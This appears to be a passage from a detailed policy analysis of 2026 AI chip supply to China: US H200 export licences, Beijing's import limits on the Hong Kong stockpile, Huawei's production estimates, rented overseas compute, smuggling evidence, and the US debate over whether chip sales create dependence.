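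Chinese companies get roughly 30% of their AI computing power from rented chips. If they lost all the rented chips, they would need 43% more capacity inside China to replace them. They are unlikely to lose all of them, because BIS can grant licences and the rule exempts small customers and recommender systems.

Future growth is a bigger problem. The Institute for Progress had expected the overseas total to reach 2.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. That increase is three times the number of H200s in Hong Kong. Tencent and Alibaba have already warned that the rule could disrupt their plans.

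Beijing now has a stronger reason to let in the chips in Hong Kong, which could replace about 60% of the computing power that Chinese companies were using overseas. But Beijing can no longer bring most of them in by itself, because Nvidia probably still owns about 500,000 of them and would have to start selling to Chinese customers again. Beijing could more easily let in the smaller number that customers or server makers appear to have bought already.

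### The position in early December

Data centres that serve Chinese companies are now partway through their 90 days. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change the threshold or the way it adds up linked sites. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that at least two suppliers of Nvidia-based servers had already stopped delivering to South-east Asian buyers. Bankers have also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

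In an article of 25 November, Kok and colleagues treat access to Nvidia chips inside China as uncertain and cite Reuters' early November report on the stored chips. AsiaOne's story on the halt includes no response from the Chinese government. The state newspaper Global Times referred to "US pressure on Nvidia" in a November headline, but it does not speak for the ministries that approve imports.

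The new rule also makes the chips in Hong Kong harder to sell elsewhere in the region. Nvidia now needs a licence to send them to most companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. American cloud companies with data centres there are the easiest alternative buyers, because the exporter only has to report those shipments. But those companies would need a licence to rent more than about 758 of the chips to Chinese customers.

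## What did the limits do to China's AI companies and chipmakers?

Beijing's limits worsened a shortage of computing power that US export controls had already caused. They probably did not increase Chinese chipmakers' sales in 2026, because buyers were already waiting for every chip those companies could make. The limits may have changed who bought the chips, which could matter more in later years.

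### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei doesn't publish production figures. In September, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full Epoch AI report behind that estimate puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million AI chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia.

Memory is the part Huawei finds hardest to get, so the researchers worked out how many chips each source of memory could support.

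| Huawei chip | Where its memory comes from | Estimated number in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that predates US controls | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These numbers are uncertain. The 750,000 figure is a shipping target that Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the estimate "highly speculative". But the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

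If the breakdown is about right, a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though CXMT is expanding quickly.

Huawei's other constraint is SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of its newer processors. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's Rubin. Bigger dies are also more likely to have a defect, which is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies much smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI rates the newer 950 as slower than the 910C, at about half an Nvidia H100 compared with 0.76 of one. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI normally compares speeds in FP8, an 8-bit format,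 but the 910C does not natively support it, so this comparison uses 16-bit speeds. SMIC also has little room to make more chips. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that it was running at 98% of capacity.

Huawei's chips add up to about 880,000 H100 equivalents for 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, which would put their total at about 1.1 million.

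Chinese chipmakers look much stronger when measured by their share of the Chinese market, but that share can rise because Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55% of the market in 2025, which leaves at most 45% for Chinese makers. By July 2026, press reports put the Chinese share above half. The same month, Li (2026), in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, described companies moving their spending to domestic chips as H20 supply tightened.

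Huawei's rivals are harder to assess. In self-reported test results, Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Good scores also matter little to buyers if few of the chips are available.

### Chinese chips at work

Production estimates don't show whether the chips are in use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They measured the cooling units on and around its buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, 286 megawatts in total. Spinning fans and water vapour suggested that three of them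 were operating.

To estimate the number of chips from the buildings' power, the researchers assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a wide 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

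The study is only a partial check on Huawei's sales, because it uses estimates of those sales to work out what the buildings hold. It is better evidence that Huawei chips are running on a large scale. Even the low end of its estimated range is comparable to the 30,000 to 50,000 licensed H200s that had probably reached all of mainland China by early November. A fourth building should open around 22 December, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), but the next, which will use Ascend 950s, is not due until early 2028.

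The best evidence for the newer chip, Huawei's Ascend 950, comes from DeepSeek. On 1 December the company published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the chip and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first text was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

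Those are good speeds, but the requests in the sample were unusually easy to serve. They averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, and 97.2% of that came from a cache of earlier calculations, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens per request, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). The speeds also come from the 950DT, the version with fast memory, which makes up only about a fifth of Huawei's estimated output.

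DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips, and the software it released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell. Still, its use of Huawei chips is a real change. After Washington reopened H20 sales in 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek was still running most of its traffic on Western hardware. In April 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek warned that its V4 model would have limited capacity until the second half of the year, when it expected supplies of Huawei's Ascend 950. Those chips seem to have arrived roughly on time.

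### The Hong Kong stockpile in Huawei chips

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and an Ascend 950 has 8,000. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, equal to 1.19 million Ascend 950s. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Huawei makes 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, so on paper the stored H200s have more computing power than that year's entire Ascend 950 output.

Huawei also made 910Cs. Including those, the stockpile equals about 68% of Huawei's output for the year, or eight months of production, and about 55% of the estimated output of all Chinese chipmakers.

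TPP measures only arithmetic performance, so the table also compares the stockpile and Huawei's output on memory, using the same production estimate and each chip's published specifications.

| Measure | 600,000 H200s | Huawei's 2026 output | Stockpile as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 600,000 | 880,000 | 68% |
| Total memory bandwidth | 2.9 million TB/s | 3.9 million TB/s | 75% |
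| Total memory capacity | 85 million GB | 182 million GB | 47% |

So the result is much the same whether a company needs fast arithmetic or fast memory. Huawei's chips compare better on memory capacity, since even the slower 950PR has 128 gigabytes.

Networking is one of two factors that TPP leaves out and that are harder to measure. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them, and its newest system is designed to connect 8,192. At that size, it cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance depends on how well engineers can keep related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

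The other is software, where Huawei is well behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts in H100 equivalents, cautions against relying on operations per second alone.

For training, 600,000 H200s were probably more useful than 1.19 million Ascend 950s. Comparing the chips by their specifications is probably fairer for running a model that engineers have already adapted to Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek has done.

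Chinese chipmakers would have worried about unlimited sales because of how much computing power the H200s would have added. The two million H200s that companies reportedly ordered in December 2025 would have had more than twice the computing power of everything Huawei made in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million would exceed what China could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

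### Where AI companies ran short

Chinese companies complained about computing power before Beijing's limits could have had much effect. On 13 January, the day Washington cleared the H200, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described the industry's concern about a computing gap with the United States.

During 2026 the shortage was visible mostly in services to customers. In April Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese developers were raising prices and ending subscriptions with unlimited use. OpenAI and Anthropic were also raising prices and limiting use, so problems specific to China cannot fully explain these changes. In July the start-up Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing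 the race*.

The clearest statements from large companies came in November, in response to the new US rule on renting chips abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that less access to advanced computing could lengthen the development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model: "It sets everyone back in China." A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Kok and colleagues do not quote either man criticising Beijing's import limits, but a Chinese executive would have good reason to avoid such criticism on an earnings call.

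Chinese companies got around the shortage mainly by renting chips abroad. By the end of 2026, they were expected to have the equivalent of roughly one million H100s in foreign data centres, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. They had been renting more and more since the first US controls in 2022, and Beijing's H200 policy gave them another reason to continue.

Some companies got more out of old chips. LMSYS, a research group that develops software for running language models, noted in *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) that H20s were still in wide use in August. DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and at one byte each, the weights alone take up the memory of at least 17 H20s, compared with 12 H200s. Engineers can run the model on H20s, but it takes a lot of effort, and better chips would have made it easier.

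Documented smuggling contributed less. The network that a senior Democrat cited in Congress in January had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, equal in value to about 6,000 H200s at the price Nvidia planned for China. Such cases give only a minimum, because they leave out the chips that investigators missed. Memory smuggled in despite Washington's ban may have mattered more than smuggled processors. Epoch AI's estimates imply that without it, Huawei could have made about 230,000 fewer chips in 2026, a drop of around 15%.

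Start-ups were worse placed than the big internet companies, which own data centres and had priority for H200 approvals. Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho expects that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax will have to rent computing power from their competitors. Beijing allowed large buyers about 10,000 H200s each, which would have widened the gap unless those buyers rented some of the chips out.

### The models are about three months behind

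The shortage has not pushed China's best models far behind the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although American companies can buy any chip Nvidia sells.

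Epoch AI finds a similar lag using its own index of model capability, on which the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points at its launch in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models at 53. These scores are consistent with a three-month lag, because Raschka measures the time since the first closed model reached a given score, and Kimi can be behind that model while beating others.

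The chip shortage did harm that benchmark scores don't measure. A developer trains a model once and can rent chips in Malaysia to do it, but it then needs enough chips to serve every customer. In July, Moonshot had a model near the frontier but could not sell more subscriptions to it.

Companies also need time to train and release a model after they get chips. Most of the H200s in Hong Kong seem to have arrived after mid-July, so they could have contributed little to a model released in October even if Beijing had let them in immediately. Any harm to model quality should be easier to see in 2027, but by then it will be hard to separate from the effects of the US rule on rented chips.

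The small gap also doesn't prove that Chinese chips are good enough for training. The South China Morning Post wrote in April that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined whether that was technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese developers can do more without Nvidia than they could in 2025, when DeepSeek's attempt failed.

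### How much of the shortage came from Beijing

If one million H100 equivalents abroad are 30% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, the total is about 3.3 million, and letting in the 600,000 H200s would have raised it by roughly 18%. The one million and the 30% come from different organisations, and the one million was a projection for the end of the year, so the true increase could easily be 10% or 25%.

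That is a large loss for companies that were turning away customers. But it is the most they could have lost to Beijing's policy in 2026, since it assumes that they could otherwise have had all 600,000 chips. Washington's licence terms were also delaying deliveries in the spring. Beijing's limits deprived Chinese companies of these chips for between a few months and most of the year, depending on how quickly both governments could have moved.

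US export controls had a much bigger effect than China's limits. Without them, Chinese companies could have bought Blackwell chips, and even 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output would have given them 1.15 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice the Hong Kong stockpile. Huawei could also have kept using TSMC to make its chips and bought foreign HBM openly. Chips would still have been expensive, because buyers wanted more than Nvidia could make, but China would not have had to depend on SMIC and a dwindling stock of foreign memory.

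### What Chinese chipmakers gained

The limits contributed little to Huawei's higher production in 2026. Huawei already had more customers than it could supply. To produce more, it needed more memory and more capacity at SMIC, and keeping H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse didn't help it get either. Most of the growth was also already under way. Workers began clearing land for the Horinger campus in October 2023, more than two years before Trump allowed H200 sales.

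The limits did directly affect domestic chipmakers' market share. Suppose domestic chips supplied 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and H200s supplied 50,000. Leaving out Nvidia's other products, the domestic share would be 96%. With another 600,000 H200s it would be 63%, even though Chinese companies had made and sold the same number of chips. When James wrote in August that homemade chips had cornered the Chinese market and that it was "already too late for Nvidia", he was partly describing a market that Nvidia could barely enter. The three million RTX Pro cards that Chinese internet companies had ordered by October suggest that many buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips.

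Beijing's earlier pressure over the H20 is more likely than the H200 limits to have changed what companies bought, since large orders never came after Washington reopened H20 sales. But by 2026, buyers may have had commercial reasons to choose other chips. According to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*, Reuters reported that the Ascend 950PR performed much better than the H20, though worse than the H200.

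The limits probably helped Chinese chipmakers most by leading good engineers to work with their chips. In July, Liu (2026) reported in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* that China's AI giants were buying more domestic chips and that Beijing was pressing them directly to do so. Industry sources also told Liu that this shift had been building for years. DeepSeek, for example, had tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 and was working closely with Huawei before it released V4 in April 2026, so the H200 limits cannot have started its move to Huawei. But with plentiful H200s, it would have had less reason to finish the work. Now that DeepSeek has published the resulting software, other companies can run their models on Huawei's chips with less effort, and some may stay with Huawei even if Beijing later lets the H200 in.

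## What does the episode show about the US argument over selling chips to China?

In the American argument over the H200, most people assumed that Washington would decide how many chips China got. Supporters of sales expected Chinese companies to buy the chips and keep building on American technology, while opponents expected them to buy enough to shrink the US lead in computing power. Beijing then let in so few chips that neither prediction was properly tested.

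### The case for selling

The basic argument dates from July 2025, when the administration reopened H20 sales to China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said then that the United States should keep its best chips from China but compete with Huawei for market share (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

A Chinese company that buys H200s keeps building on Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei loses both the sale and the engineers' feedback. Nvidia can spend the money on designing better chips, which American companies get first. Because Blackwell stays off limits, the Chinese buyer remains a generation behind.

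Jensen Huang still defended the principle before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, though he did not mention the H200. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that the country should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had made the industrial case in January, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology companies.

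Refusing to sell also has a drawback, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). If China can't get American chips, it will work harder on making its own, and may end up with an industry that competes with Nvidia everywhere. Hsu (2026), of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that blocking individual chips matters less than it did, because the competition now depends on data centres, power supply and speed of deployment.

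Administration officials thought the number of H200s would be too small to matter and that licensing let them control that number, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for selling the chips, because a shipment too small to help Chinese AI is probably also too small to keep Chinese developers on CUDA or take much business from Huawei.

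### The case against

Opponents of the sales point to the shortage of chips in China. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) made this argument the day before Trump announced the sales. It also argued that withholding Blackwell chips was less of a safeguard than supporters believed, because a lab can make up for having older chips by buying more of them. The institute estimated that Chinese labs could use H200s to match American training clusters for about 50% more money, some of which Beijing would probably pay.

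The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that an advantage in computing power compounds, because more chips mean better products, more revenue and more research. Carnegie thought it mattered whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand chips or several million. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, said the H200 would fill the biggest gap in China's AI industry, high-end computing power for training.

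The military argument is partly the same. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so relieving it would help the army as well as everyone else. Some lawmakers make a more direct claim. At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of raising profits for years by putting national security at risk. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

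### How far sales could shift the balance

The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips made in 2026. The lower figure uses the speed of Blackwell chips on 8-bit numbers, and the higher one uses their speed on 4-bit numbers, a format that H200s do not support.

With unlimited H200 sales, the US lead would fall to between 4.0 and 1.3 times at 8 bits, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times if American companies made full use of 4-bit calculation. These ranges come from scenarios with several assumptions:

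- Chinese buyers spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, which gets them about 70% as much computing power.
- Beijing adds subsidies of up to $15 billion.
- In some scenarios chipmakers cannot expand production, so H200s for China displace Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies.
- Chinese companies are free to buy. The institute noted that Beijing had put no restrictions on the H200.

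The last assumption failed within weeks.

These ratios cover one year's production. The lead in all the chips each country owns is smaller, roughly 10 to 1, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The article accepts that sales will happen and proposes that Washington monitor that ratio to decide how many chips to allow.

Epoch AI's later production estimates allow a rough check. They put Nvidia's 2026 output at the equivalent of about 23 million H100s and Chinese chipmakers' output at about 1.1 million. The table adds H200s to the Chinese figure, counting each as one H100.

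| H200s reaching the mainland | What the number represents | Chinese chips plus H200s | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No sales | 1.1 million | 21 |
| 50,000 | The most that big internet companies probably received | 1.15 million | 20 |
| 650,000 | Those chips and the Hong Kong stockpile | 1.75 million | 13 |
| 2,000,000 | Orders reported in December 2025 | 3.1 million | 7 |

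The last column does not measure the US lead, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Google and AMD also make AI chips. But it supports Carnegie's point about quantity. The H200s that Beijing let in barely change the ratio, while two million would have cut it by two thirds. The Institute for Progress gets lower figures, partly because it accounts for Chinese orders taking production away from American ones.

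In March 2026 the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the US rule could permit up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as the chips China could manufacture that year. That implies Chinese output of 250,000 H100 equivalents, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The institute may have left out Huawei chips built with foreign memory, which Epoch AI includes, but Huawei chips with Chinese memory alone come to about 500,000, so the institute probably underestimated Chinese production. A million H200s would still have nearly doubled China's supply of new chips.

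### What each side expected of Beijing

Huang was the most optimistic. Critics in the Washington Examiner quoted an interview in which he said he believed China's leaders when they claimed to want an open market. But in January, Chinese customs officials were turning H200s away.

Sacks had doubts within days of Trump's announcement. "They're rejecting our chips," he told Bloomberg's television programme on 12 December 2025, adding that he thought China wanted "semiconductor independence" (TTNews, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). The headline of Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) went further than his quoted words, but the report did say he thought China had figured out what Washington was trying to do.

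Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already said in public that the aim of selling chips to China was to make it dependent on American technology, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to refuse the chips.

Sacks was relying on an unspecified news article, and BIS had not yet written its rule. He turned out to be right about the direction of Chinese policy, but his "they" treated the Chinese government and Chinese companies as one group, when they wanted different things. The companies never rejected the H200. Exporters asked Washington for permission to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which describes records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Some of those requests may overlap, if two server makers applied to supply the same customer. Buyers also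 had reasons to ask for more chips than they needed. Even so, a third of the total would be far more than Beijing ever let in.

The same records are evidence against the officials' expectation that licensing would keep the number small. BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. (Tencent's allowance exceeds the 100,000-per-company limit reported by the Financial Times, perhaps because the limit applied to each subsidiary.) The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Few of the chips reached the mainland, as the officials had predicted, but mostly because of Beijing's limits on purchases.

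CNAS came closest to predicting what China would do. In December 2025, it wrote that the idea of China staying "hooked" on American technology ignored Beijing's drive for self-reliance. It expected a "dual-track strategy" of using foreign chips to relieve the shortage in training while building up a domestic industry. This fairly describes the plan reported in July 2026, which would use some H200s for training and give Chinese chips priority for inference. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had described the same conflict between dependence and self-reliance when Washington reopened H20 sales.

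The Institute for Progress correctly expected Beijing to protect demand for domestic chips with procurement rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. It also expected private companies to buy large numbers of H200s, because China had nothing comparable. The companies wanted to, but Beijing limited their purchases too.

### What the refusal does to the dependence argument

The policy of selling chips to China needed Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing mostly withheld it. This is a serious problem for supporters, who argued that sales would create lasting dependence on US chips. Offering good chips at a good price is not enough to do that if the Chinese government can cut off purchases whenever it thinks companies are coming to rely on them.

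Brookings' *Ball game's over* (June 2026) concluded that American chip companies had "exactly zero" of the Chinese AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. It compared chips with payment cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, improved. China agreed to open the market after losing a World Trade Organization case in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment until 2024, and Visa is still waiting for a licence.

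The figure did not stay at zero, because some H200s arrived that summer and Chinese companies also ordered millions of Nvidia's RTX Pro cards. The comparison with payment cards may still be a good guide to Beijing's patience, but shops could use UnionPay while it was improving. A lab that needs ten thousand fast chips this year cannot train on chips that Huawei has not made yet.

Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation explains the same facts more convincingly. *Don't Feed the Beast* (Smith, 2025) called H200 sales a "colossal mistake" before Trump approved them. A year later, Smith responded to Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, who claimed that China had welcomed Huang's resignation because its government did not want its companies buying Nvidia chips. Smith thinks Luckey is half right. His essay, which Heritage published on 3 December and RealClearPolitics listed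 as *China Wants Nvidia Out, Just Not Yet* (2026), argues that Beijing wants to eliminate Nvidia's chips eventually but protects its companies' access to them for now.

Two of the facts in EconoTimes' summary of the essay are hard to explain if Beijing did not want the chips. China condemned Washington's rule on rented chips as economic coercion the day after it was announced, and threatened countermeasures. The New York Times also reported that China's Ministry of State Security had helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years. The reported smuggling is stronger evidence than the protest, because Beijing might have objected to any new US restriction on principle.

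According to Smith, Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia, and figures from the Institute for Progress support this. The institute estimates that American chips provide about two thirds of the AI computing power available to China. Legal purchases account for 18% of the total, smuggling for 22% and renting abroad for 23%. Most of the American share did not come from the sales policy, so it is poor evidence that H200 sales would create dependence, but it does suggest that developers would have kept using Nvidia chips if Beijing had let them.

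The other benefits were also small. Demand for Huawei's chips already exceeded supply, so extra H200s could have taken little revenue from it in 2026, unless they pushed prices down. Sales to China would also have added little to Nvidia's research money. Hopper sales there were only about 2% of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. At the planned price, the two million H200s reportedly ordered would have brought in about 14% of a year's data-centre revenue, based on the last two quarters. But supply was limiting Nvidia's growth, so much of that would have replaced sales to other customers.

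### Whether Washington spoiled its own offer

Supporters of chip sales can reply that China never got a straightforward offer. H200 sales required customer screening, a laboratory test, shipment through the United States and a 25% charge, and licences took months.

This explanation doesn't fit the dates well. Beijing paused orders before BIS had published its terms. By the autumn, buyers had accepted the terms on billions of dollars' worth of chips, and most of the H200s were still held up on the Chinese side. Fear of tampering during the detour probably wasn't decisive either, because regulators told companies they could use the same chips in Hong Kong.

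A better version of the reply concerns the reliability of US supply. Brookings argues that after the reversals over the H20, Beijing expected Washington to cut off the H200 too as soon as Chinese companies relied on it. Scott's remark about slamming the door suggests this fear was reasonable. No president could have removed it, since Congress or the next president could always change the terms. If Chinese companies must trust US supply before they will depend on it, then even before Nvidia sold China any H200s, American politics may have ruled out the strategy of making them dependent.

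### The surge opponents feared

China did not get a large increase in computing power from licensed H200s, which makes the case against selling them less urgent. Opponents can answer that Beijing could change its mind at any time. That was a fair warning until Nvidia stopped shipping in November, because the Hong Kong stockpile was so close to the mainland. Now Nvidia would also have to agree to sell the chips it still owns in Hong Kong.

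Opponents can also argue that the danger of a sale depends on who decides how the chips are used. If Beijing allows H200 imports only for training, each chip helps Chinese AI more than the ratios in the table suggest. That is a good reason not to treat small sales as harmless, but the licensed chips were few compared with those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Smuggling probably brought far more chips into China than the licences did. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on ChinaTechNews.com. The Institute for Progress expects the total to reach about a million by the end of 2026. The two organisations may count differently, but their figures imply that smugglers will bring in about 340,000 chips during 2026.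 That is at least six times the number of licensed H200s that the big internet companies probably received on the mainland.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reach a similar conclusion from trade statistics in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it shipped them. But servers that travelled through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. According to SemiAnalysis's own data, China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling.

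Huang told senators he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had earlier been certain that they were not, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

Supporters of licensed sales can say that a ban never kept the chips out of China, and that licensed sales at least involve a named buyer and a tariff. Opponents can say that the ban needed better enforcement, and that licensed chips would have added to the smuggled ones. The opponents' argument seems stronger for 2026, because Chinese buyers were short of chips even with every source combined.

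### Claims that 2026 did not test

Nobody knows whether a plentiful and dependable supply of H200s would have kept Chinese developers on CUDA. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips does not settle the question, because it began before the H200 dispute. Brookings warned in 2025 that US bans would speed up China's chip industry, and the Institute for Progress replied in effect that Beijing would build up that industry whatever Washington did. Because both governments were restricting the same chips in 2026, nobody can separate the effect of American restrictions on Chinese chipmaking from the effect of Chinese ones.

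The effect on Chinese models is just as hard to judge. Chinese developers had very few licensed H200s, but they also used rented chips and probably smuggled ones, and their best models stayed about three months behind the American leaders. A million more chips might have closed the gap or gone mostly to serving customers.

The evidence on military use concerns who was approved to buy the chips. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all received US approvals and appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after their licences were approved. BIS also cleared sales to New Matrix, a company with an empty registered office and ties to a sanctioned investment fund, according to New York Times reporting cited in the ChinaTechNews.com commentary. This is good evidence of weak screening, but it does not establish that the Chinese army used a licensed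 H200. The army had little chance to do so, because nearly all of the approved chips are still outside the mainland.
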